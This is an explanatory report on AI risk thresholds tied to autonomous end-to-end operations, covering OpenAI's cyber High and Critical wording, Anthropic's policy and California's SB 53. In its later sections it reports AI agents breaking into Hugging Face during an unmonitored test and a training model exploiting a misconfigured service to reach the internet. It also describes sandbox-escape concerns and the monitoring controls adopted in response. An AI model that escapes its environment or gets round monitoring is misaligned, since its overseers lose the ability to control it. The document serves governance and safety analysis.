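# AI risk thresholds that depend on a model carrying out an entire operation on its own

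## What a capability threshold is and how autonomy enters it

Several companies that develop advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies describing the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need special protection and what the company will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers these commitments. Some frameworks reserve their highest thresholds for a model that can carry out a whole harmful operation, such as breaking into a company's network and stealing its files, with little or no human direction. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, similarly includes cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

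### How a safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined them later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and to describe in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. OpenAI keeps a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet that requirement.

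OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy, has staff begin with a threat model, meaning a plausible route by which a model could lead to severe harm. OpenAI puts the bar for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff use the threat model to describe what a model would have to be able to do, and that description is the threshold. They choose in advance which test scores would serve as a warning, then run automated tests on each new frontier model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results, can ask for slower tests by human experts, and recommends what to do. The committee weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not determine its recommendation.

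OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level needs safeguards before release. Critical covers abilities that open a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. A model at that level also needs safeguards during development, since an insider, a thief or the model itself might do damage before release. OpenAI first rated a model Critical for cyber abilities in September 2026. It explained in *Path to Astra* that the model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework. It was still using the old labels in November, when it rated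 a specialised security model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

Thresholds differ in how firmly they bind the developers that set them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs each threshold with measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and with more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the more ambitious measures unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. A reader who learns that a model has crossed a threshold therefore still has to check what the developer promised to do in response.

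### Thresholds and usage policies

A capability threshold binds the developer and takes effect when a model has a certain ability, even if nobody has yet misused it. A usage policy, by contrast, is a developer's set of rules that forbid customers from doing certain things, and it is triggered by what a user does or asks for. The developer enforces it by training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and closing those that break the rules.

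Capability thresholds and usage policies overlap in practice. Anthropic says that once a model can help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, its developer will probably need to detect usage-policy violations quickly, among other protections. Crossing a threshold can therefore require a company to enforce its usage policy much more strictly in one area and to show that the enforcement works.

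Which of them covers a given harm has mostly depended on the size of the harm. In *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a policy for catastrophic risks, and placed disinformation and fraud in a wider scheme of usage rules, misuse detection and account blocking. Fraud and disinformation are diffuse misuse, meaning abuse that harms many victims, with each loss far below catastrophic size.

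A hypothetical example shows why such abuse falls below the thresholds. Suppose a gang uses a model to cheat a million people out of $2,000 each. The total is $2 billion, twice the amount in SB 53, but the law counts only damage from a single incident, and a million separate thefts may well not qualify as one. OpenAI's threshold is at least a hundred times higher than the gang's total.

Size is only part of the explanation. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it passes five tests:

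- there is a plausible causal path from the model to severe harm;
- evaluations can measure the relevant ability;
- the harm would be severe;
- nobody could have brought about the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021;
- the harm strikes at once, or nobody can repair it.

Ordinary fraud would probably not meet the last three criteria, because it is not new, its losses build up gradually, and banks and police can respond while it is going on. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it removed persuasion, the ability to change people's opinions, from the framework in April 2025. It argued that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations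 of misuse.

Most developers chose to exclude diffuse misuse, but the concept of a capability threshold doesn't require this. METR's comparison quotes a Meta framework that lists fully automated scams among its catastrophic outcomes and a Google DeepMind framework that includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation.

### The stages of an operation

The phrase "end-to-end" recurs in the frameworks and means covering every stage of an operation, from choosing or entering the target to the final effect. The stages of a network intrusion are fairly standard. The attackers pick a victim and find out from outside who works there, which machines face the internet and what software those machines run. They get in, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw. The first machine they reach seldom holds anything valuable, so they spread to others and gain wider permissions. They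 copy out the data they want, then demand a ransom, sell the data or pass it to an intelligence service.

Fraud and influence campaigns have a comparable shape, though the fit is loose.

| Stage | Network intrusion | Fraud | Influence campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Pick an organisation worth attacking | Pick people with savings who are easy to reach | Pick an audience and an opinion to shift |
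| Reconnaissance | Map machines, software and staff | Learn about a victim's family, job and worries | Learn what the audience argues about and whom it trusts |
| Entry | Use a flaw or a stolen password | Make contact and win trust | Set up believable accounts and join the conversation |
| Spreading | Move to other machines and gain permissions | Move the victim to other platforms and larger sums | Get real people and news outlets to repeat the message |
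| Taking | Copy the data out | Receive the payment | Hold the audience's attention |
| Using | Extort, sell or spy | Move the money out of reach | Turn the changed opinion into votes, protest or distrust |

Anyone writing a threshold should consider that "the model completed the whole operation" is a much clearer criterion for a network intrusion than for an attempt to influence an election. An intrusion to steal a file ends when the file leaves the network, which can be checked. Fraud also has a checkable end in the payment, but the next stage requires bank accounts and sometimes people hired to hold them, which a model cannot simply produce by generating text. An influence campaign aims to change what people believe and do, and it is hard to tell when, or whether, it has succeeded.

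### A scale of human involvement

OpenAI defines its thresholds as descriptions of what a model might "help someone do" or "do on its own". Those are the two ends of a scale, and much real activity lies between them. Four steps are enough for most purposes. Take an invented attacker who wants the customer records of a shipping company:

1. The model answers questions. The attacker asks how a certain login system works, then does everything himself.
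2. The model performs single steps. He tells it to write a convincing email to the payroll office, or to scan a list of machines for a known flaw, and he decides what to do with each result.
3. The model performs most steps with human approvals. It finds a way in, proposes the next move and carries it out once he agrees.
4. The model receives only a goal. He types that he wants the customer records, and comes back later to collect them.

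A decision point is a moment when a human chooses, approves or redirects what the model does next. An attacker who asks the model questions makes every decision himself, while one who gives it a goal makes only one decision, at the start. At the approval step, the model may do nearly all of the technical work while the human still makes the most important choices, such as which company to attack and whether to release the stolen files. A statement that a model did "90 percent of the work" therefore doesn't show who made those choices.

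### Three ways to write a threshold

Developers and lawmakers have put thresholds into words in three ways, each of which needs different evidence.

One way to set a threshold is by uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person could already do without it. Microsoft and Amazon largely write their cyber thresholds this way in the frameworks that METR quotes. Magic, a smaller developer, has a cyber condition that is met if the model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by a factor of at least ten. An invented example of an uplift rule is that a model crosses the line if office IT staff who use it break into a test network in a week, when similar staff with only a search engine need two months. Testing this rule takes people, a comparison group and a baseline, and the result depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. OpenAI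 compares help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's baseline is other public research and existing tools.

A threshold can also be defined by what the model can do alone. In an invented example, a model crosses the threshold if, told only to fetch the payroll file from a well-defended test network, it succeeds in three attempts out of ten without help. Testers don't need a comparison group. They put the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and see how far it gets. This test is limited because the result depends on how closely the simulated network resembles a real, defended one.

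The remaining way to define a threshold is by the harm that results. An invented example is *a model crosses the line if its release would probably add more than $1 billion a year to losses from computer crime.* This kind of threshold comes closest to what people care about, but no laboratory can measure the harm. Someone has to estimate how many criminals would use the model, how well defenders would respond, and what would have happened without it.

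The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model that teaches patiently but loses track of its task after twenty minutes of independent work might give amateurs enormous uplift and still fail to finish an intrusion alone. A model that does finish one alone may add little to the total harm if it uses methods that any criminal can already buy cheaply as a service.

Frameworks and laws often combine the methods. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires uplift large enough to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". The SB 53 clause requires both catastrophic damage and a model that acted without meaningful oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same law requires only expert-level assistance. Similarly, OpenAI's High threshold for biology depends on help to novices, while its High threshold for cyber mainly concerns automation.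 So the top tiers do not generally require autonomy, which appears chiefly where the danger is a computer operation that a model could, in principle, run from beginning to end.

OpenAI's framework also lists "long-range autonomy" as a separate subject for research. This is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack without human direction, including tricking people where necessary. It is listed only for research, with no High or Critical level, because the company considered the threat models too immature.

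### What a model can do, and what a human did

People discussing real attacks mix up the model's capability, meaning how much it could do unaided, with conduct, meaning how much a human did in the particular case.

How independently a model acts in an operation can differ from how independently it is able to act. A gang's model might be able to run a whole intrusion, even if the leader approves every step because he is afraid of hitting a hospital by mistake. Conversely, a mediocre model that someone uses to attack five thousand neglected servers might get into a handful of them without human help, but that would be poor evidence that it could defeat a well-defended target.

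OpenAI's thresholds concern capability, so the company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what attackers might later get out of the model. A human's involvement in a real attack therefore does not show that the model needed help. The person may have stepped in out of caution or curiosity, or because they were quicker at one stage. The SB 53 clause, however, describes conduct, specifically the model acting without meaningful oversight, although the law calls for developers to judge beforehand whether a model has capabilities that could lead to such an incident.

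Anthropic's table is headed "capability or usage threshold", and one of its thresholds depends partly on usage. It concerns models that people rely on heavily and give extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could reach that threshold by giving an existing model more access, even if the model is only moderately capable of acting on its own.

### The dispute

The case for a trigger based on full automation starts from the scarcity of skilled attackers. OpenAI says it worries that removing such bottlenecks would let existing attacks grow in volume and upset the balance between attack and defence. Critics answer that the danger may arrive earlier. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could "massively boost humans" before it automates their work, and calls the Critical cyber threshold extremely high. It nevertheless expresses only limited concern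 about cyber misuse of models that a company runs on its own computers, arguing that small abuses will probably come to light before large ones and the company can then withdraw the model. A rule based on harm would avoid the argument over whether the model or a human did the work, but it would rest on forecasts that nobody can check before release. People also disagree about whether a model that can run a fraud, an extortion scheme or an influence campaign from start to finish should trigger the same duties as one that can run a cyberattack, even when no single victim loses very much.

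## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds, clause by clause

Much of this dispute concerns a few lines that OpenAI wrote in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. Neither version requires a model to carry out a whole operation to reach the highest level, Critical, and carrying one out may not be enough.

### The 2023 wording

The beta version of OpenAI's framework (2023) used four levels of cyber risk. A Low model gave attackers meaningful help only with tasks such as translation. A Medium model made skilled attackers faster at their main tasks, and OpenAI suggested a threshold of more than twofold time savings. OpenAI defined High and Critical by what a model could do on its own rather than by how much it sped people up.

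A model reached High if it could work out how to exploit valuable flaws in hardened targets (systems set up to resist attack), or if it could execute a whole operation after someone had given it a detailed strategy. It reached Critical if it could produce working code to exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in all software projects. It also reached Critical if it could devise a new strategy itself and carry it out, given only a goal.

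The beta allowed OpenAI to release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its protections in place, and to develop it further only if that score was High or lower. Since 2025, staff have rated a model's ability with its refusals mostly switched off and judged the protections separately. OpenAI could therefore call Astra Critical in September 2026 and announce in the same post that it was safe enough to release.

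### What changed in 2025

Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* acknowledged that argument but regretted the loss of a scale that had helped people think about what different models could do. In cyber, the cut removed Medium, the level that OpenAI had defined by how much time a model saved an attacker.

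| Level and route | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Saves skilled attackers a lot of time | Dropped |
| High, by exploits | Works out high-value exploits against hardened targets, unaided | Automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws |
| High, by operations | Executes a whole operation unaided, from a detailed strategy | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets |
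| Critical, by exploits | Builds zero-day exploits in all software projects, unaided | Builds them in many hardened critical systems, unaided |
| Critical, by operations | Devises and executes new strategies against hardened targets, from a goal alone | Same wording |

The High threshold became easier to reach, at least on paper. The new definition drops the phrase "without human intervention," which appeared in both halves of the old one, and changes the targets from hardened to reasonably hardened.

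The new wording makes it easier to prove that a model has reached the Critical threshold. Nobody could have shown that a model finds zero-days in all software, because that would require testing it on every program in existence. The threshold now refers to "many" systems, so testing a sample can be enough. OpenAI's explanation beside the new wording still refers to "exploits for all software", apparently a leftover from 2023.

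### The wording of High

OpenAI's High threshold begins with a general test, which a model meets if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A bottleneck is anything that keeps attackers from doing more than they do now, and OpenAI seems to have mainly had a shortage of skilled people in mind. The beta version of its framework called the execution of an attack "a scarce skill that is generally learned from experience".

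"Removes" is a strong requirement. A model that lets a team of intruders work twice as fast has eased their staff shortage without ending it, and would have been roughly Medium under the beta. "Scaling" concerns the number of attacks more than the sophistication of each one, so a model that runs thousands of routine intrusions is very much the kind High is meant to cover.

The words "including by" introduce two ways a model could remove a bottleneck. It could automate "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". "Including" ordinarily introduces examples rather than a complete list, and on that reading a model could be High because it removed some other bottleneck. Suppose a model can't break into anything but can manage ten thousand machines that criminals have already broken into, picking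 out the valuable ones and maintaining access. That work would otherwise need a large staff, so the model has removed an obstacle to scaling even though it fits neither example.

"Including by" lets OpenAI rate a model High when neither example applies, but it gives outsiders little ground for insisting that the company must. Version 2 doesn't list the other bottlenecks that would count, and OpenAI has not treated every bottleneck as grounds for a High rating. In the beta, it also described non-programming work as "a sizable bottleneck for threat actors", but still rated models that helped only with such work Low because the skills involved were not very specialised.

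The phrase "reasonably hardened targets" presumably excludes a forgotten server that still has its factory password and includes an ordinary company that installs its updates and watches its network. OpenAI's table doesn't define "reasonably", so whoever builds the test network partly determines the rating. "Operationally relevant" is also undefined, but it probably means flaws that real intruders could use, rather than textbook bugs.

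### The wording of Critical

To reach Critical through exploits, a "tool-augmented" model must produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" and do so "without human intervention". Testers may give the model software such as debuggers and scanners, but may not help it use them. Requiring a "functional" exploit is stricter than the beta's High level, which accepted a proof of concept.

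As written, the Critical threshold allows no human intervention. But when OpenAI explained Astra's rating in *Path to Astra*, it referred to a person not "guiding each step", which is looser. A researcher who checks in once a day and tells the model to abandon a dead end has intervened, but hasn't guided each step. If OpenAI applies the looser test in practice, Critical is somewhat easier to reach than the framework suggests.

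A model reaches Critical through operations if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given "only a high level desired goal". For example, a person can ask for a shipping company's customer records. If he also tells the model to start with a certain contractor's stolen password, he has supplied part of the strategy.

The word "novel" excludes many operations that a model could carry out alone. OpenAI's examples of novelty are newly found zero-days and new methods of command and control (the hidden channel through which intruders send orders to machines they have taken over). It worries about such operations because they are "unpredictable and scarce". Suppose someone tells a model to steal a hospital group's records, and the model does so with no further human help, by sending staff to a false login page and then moving around the network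 with well-known tools. Because the methods are old, on a plain reading this performance shows a High model and not a Critical one.

### Either condition is enough

Full autonomy isn't sufficient for Critical, then, and it isn't necessary either, because OpenAI joined the two routes with "OR" and confirmed in *Path to Astra* that a model meets the threshold if it satisfies either condition. A model can meet it by finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them, without choosing a victim, entering a network, copying files or demanding money.

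Astra seems to have qualified through the exploit condition. OpenAI described expert assessments of exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and its plain-language explanation of the rating paraphrases only that condition. OpenAI did not claim in the post that Astra had devised and run a new kind of attack from start to finish. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised security model that OpenAI rated Critical in November, looks similar. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report, also explained that rating only by the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws.

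In the beta, OpenAI said it included exploits because high-value ones are scarce and people "of many skill levels" can use one once it exists. A model that writes them could therefore cause a great deal of damage even if humans run every attack. The exploit route is partly a rule about uplift, although OpenAI phrased it as a rule about what the model does alone, so OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend less purely on a model carrying out an entire operation by itself than people often assume.

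### Severe harm

OpenAI defines severe harm in a footnote as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but the definitions of High and Critical don't refer to that bar. The bar matters earlier, when the company decides which dangers to track, and later, when it judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

So testers can rate a model High without showing that it could do damage on this scale. But safeguards could pass the company's review while regularly letting through small break-ins, because the harm they must prevent is enormous. OpenAI says its other safety measures deal with smaller harms, and that it set the bar high so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention.

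The footnote leaves open whether the damage has to come from one event. OpenAI says it worries that models at the High threshold will increase the volume of existing attacks. That concern makes most sense if the damage is totaled across many attacks.

### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls that meet its High standard, and it must protect against malicious users before releasing the model to outsiders. Cyber is the only category where High also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI reasons that a model good at hacking might escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) or evade monitoring, and the company would then be unable to track the other risks.

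Staff make their case in a Safeguards Report. They might argue that malicious users can't get round the model's refusals, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misbehaviour by the model itself, they are also allowed to argue that it can't carry out tasks autonomously. That would be hard to argue for a model that reached the High threshold by automating whole operations, but it might still work for one that reached it by finding flaws. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

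The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own protections if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic criticism that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

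For the Critical threshold, version 2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the threshold.

### Long-range Autonomy

In the beta, OpenAI tracked "model autonomy" as its own category, with four levels that ran from a model taking single steps on instruction to a model surviving and copying itself in the wild. Version 2 split this category and kept thresholds for Self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, but not for Long-range Autonomy, the research category closest to a model acting entirely alone.

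OpenAI mentions a cyberattack only as an example of what such a model might carry out, so the definition could in principle cover a biological attack. Unlike the Critical cyber condition, the definition doesn't require anyone to give the model a goal.

Long-range autonomy has little effect on OpenAI's duties. Whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, staff must report on the safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI put off any decision about further requirements until the long-range autonomy category matures. A model that could run a fraud for months unaided might not come near a threshold, because fraud isn't one of the threats that High describes.

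### The December 2025 restatement

Eight months after version 2, OpenAI described High in different terms. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it announced that it would plan as though each new model might reach High. It said a High model could develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or "meaningfully assist with complex ...".

The December description's "assist" is a much lower bar than version 2's "automate". A model might spend three weeks suggesting to an experienced intruder where to look next and how to avoid setting off alarms, while he types every command. That model would have automated nothing end-to-end, and it's doubtful that it would have removed a bottleneck, but it is quite possibly High under the December description. The December exploit clause, however, is stricter than version 2's, because it specifies zero-days,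 remote attacks and well-defended systems, which version 2 doesn't for High.

One could reconcile the two texts by reading "including by" as leaving room for meaningful assistance as another way to remove a bottleneck. This seems strained, because plenty of meaningful help doesn't remove a bottleneck. It's more likely that OpenAI was summarising for a general audience and did not weigh each verb. The framework is the company's policy, and the blog post did not amend it. Still, people can quote OpenAI both for and against the claim that its High level requires full automation.

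OpenAI had reason to prepare early because its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into specially prepared systems, had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI linked the recent gains particularly to models' ability to work on their own for longer.

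### The designations of 2026

The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that OpenAI applied the label as a precaution. The company later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group can formally find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more research. "Cannot rule out" isn't one of these outcomes, but the framework also requires extra protection for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, so the statement had immediate consequences. The formal Critical designation followed on 1 September, about seven months after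 the first High label.

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development in the meantime, but on 7 August the company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, whereas the word in the framework is "halt".

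OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The paper reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra Critical.

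It's hard to say how much of this the threshold caused. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI gave that incident as a reason for the two-week pause. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model responsible, because the company had underestimated its abilities. The High duties may have allowed this, since they call for protection against a misbehaving model in large-scale internal deployment, a phrase that doesn't obviously cover a test.

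OpenAI responded with a rule outside the framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent of the inference computing power it covers. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. For Astra, the 7 August finding extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools, which is the clearest effect of the Critical threshold by itself.

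OpenAI can argue that it kept to the rule. The halt applies only until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI began specifying them on 7 August, and only work that met them continued. By 1 September it had also stated that the safeguards must stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or running end-to-end attacks, and must catch harmful actions that the model takes on its own. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

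The weakness in this defence is that OpenAI wrote the standard after it already had the model, then judged for itself that it had met that standard. The framework gave outsiders nothing to check that judgment against. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, compared with 59 percent for Sol. That is a large improvement, and other filters back up the refusals, but nobody had said beforehand what refusal rate a Critical model would need. OpenAI's conduct in August is best described as a selective pause, which is less than most readers would have expected from the word "halt".

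### The promised rewrite

In its 18 August post, OpenAI committed to "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Constantin reported the company as saying that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, which is blunter than anything in the post. Axios noted that most of the framework dates back to 2023. The operation condition at Critical does date from that year.

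OpenAI appears not to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so the April 2025 wording still stands. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described at the time as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI proposed a requirement that doesn't depend on what a model can do to a target: developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

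Eight days earlier, a model in training had used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The report also describes a control that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds.

In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub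 Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such a threshold would apply whether or not a model could carry out an attack, but it would reveal very little about what the model could do to a company's network.

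## California's SB 53 and other laws on AI acting without human oversight

OpenAI can change its own thresholds, but not the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which California enacted on 29 September 2025. The law requires developers to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risk, but it doesn't ban any model, however dangerous. The definition therefore determines what developers must write about, assess and report, and part of it depends on whether a human was overseeing the model.

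### The definition, element by element

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws, shows that the definition applies only to "frontier models". These are general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later retraining. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

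- it gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack or one of a short list of crimes, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material" or attach a probability to either word. Roughly, a risk is foreseeable if a competent developer could have seen it coming, and material if it is large enough to matter. One company might therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $5 billion theft as material, while another might leave it out of its assessments.

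The developer's part in the harm can be indirect. The definition covers developing, storing, using and deploying a model, so it can include the risk that someone will steal a model from a poorly secured server. "Materially contribute" also allows for other causes, so the developer's release of the model can still count if a criminal supplies the list of victims and the bank accounts.

In a hypothetical case, a fraud ring tells a frontier model to get money out of a state investment fund, then leaves it to work on its own. The model poses as a building contractor for several weeks and persuades the fund to send $1.1 billion in one transfer. This seems to meet every element, provided the developer could have foreseen it.

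Small changes could take the case outside the definition. If the leader of the ring reads each message and decides whether to send it, there is probably meaningful oversight. If the model takes the same total from half a million pensioners, it's doubtful whether the losses can be added together. If the ring uses a model trained with less computing power, the definition doesn't apply, even if the victims lose just as much.

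### What the SB 53 clause covers

The listed crimes are murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense", which roughly means getting people to hand over their property by lying to them. The statute therefore already covers fraud and extortion, as long as a single incident does enough damage.

Summaries sometimes overstate how much fraud the clause covers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's account of a statute with the same clause, lists "fraud" as a separate item, but the clause covers fraud only as a form of theft. An influence operation would normally fall outside the clause, because lying to change how people vote takes nobody's property.

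Because a model can't stand trial, legislators wrote SB 53 to cover conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But these crimes depend on the offender's state of mind. Theft by false pretense requires an intent to defraud, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to find the equivalent in a model. The natural solution is to ask what a person who did the same things would have intended. That is easy in the contractor example, because a person who impersonated a builder for weeks would be doing it deliberately. It would be harder if a model managing a company's invoices overcharged customers by $1 billion because it had misread its instructions.

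For a cyberattack there is no imagined human, but the statute doesn't define "cyberattack" either.

The clause covers an operation only if it has no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so any one of these, if meaningful, takes the operation outside the clause. SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful", and people can reasonably disagree about whether glancing at a dashboard once a day counts as meaningful oversight.

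### Help with weapons and help with hacking

The definition treats assistance very differently depending on its purpose. If a chemist gets expert-level help from a frontier model in making a nerve agent that kills 60 people, that help brings the case within the definition, even if he does all of the physical work himself.

Suppose a team of experienced hackers uses the same model to plan an attack on a regional power grid. The model designs the attack and writes all of the code, but the hackers choose the target, check each step and carry it out themselves. The blackout causes $3 billion in damage. The clause doesn't cover this attack, because it applies to a model "engaging in conduct" without oversight, and here humans were in charge throughout.

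Legislators said they chose the dangers on the list mainly because they were new. After vetoing an earlier bill, Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned a group of experts, who recommended focusing on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what search engines and other earlier technologies already posed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied that test in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 11 September. The committee argued that each item on the list had previously required expert knowledge, and that models could commit crimes in new ways because they could operate "with minimal or no human prompting".

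The argument works fairly well for theft and extortion, because con men have always been able to get advice but a machine that runs the whole con is new. But the argument doesn't explain why help with a cyberattack is excluded. One of the committee's examples was a model that writes the code for a virus, which is assistance. The committee had also used almost the same paragraph in July to justify a draft that did cover assistance.

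### Exclusions

SB 53 excludes several kinds of harm, even when the rest of the definition fits:

- risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model);
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it;
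- loss in the value of shares or other equity.

The exclusion for public information matters mostly for weapons. It doesn't cover a model's actions, so a model that drains a bank account isn't excluded because its method was in a textbook. The federal exclusion doesn't extend to state or foreign governments, so a foreign intelligence service's use of a model could still create a catastrophic risk.

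The equity exclusion could greatly reduce the damage counted from a cyberattack. If intruders do $300 million of damage to a company's systems and its shares then lose $4 billion in value, only the $300 million counts. Property can be intangible, however, so stolen trade secrets might add to the total if someone can value them.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted a further exclusion. In a joint letter, they asked legislators to make clear that a developer isn't responsible for models that unconnected parties have substantially modified. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the September text, quotes the letter. The enacted text contains no such rule, so if a criminal retrains a freely downloadable frontier model to steal, the model's original developer may still have contributed materially to the theft.

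### The two limbs of SB 1047

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt with hacking and autonomous crime in separate provisions. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. It applied to a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" such attacks, so the attack on the power grid would have counted even if a human had carried it out using precise instructions from the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) confirms that the quoted wording was in the version that legislators passed.

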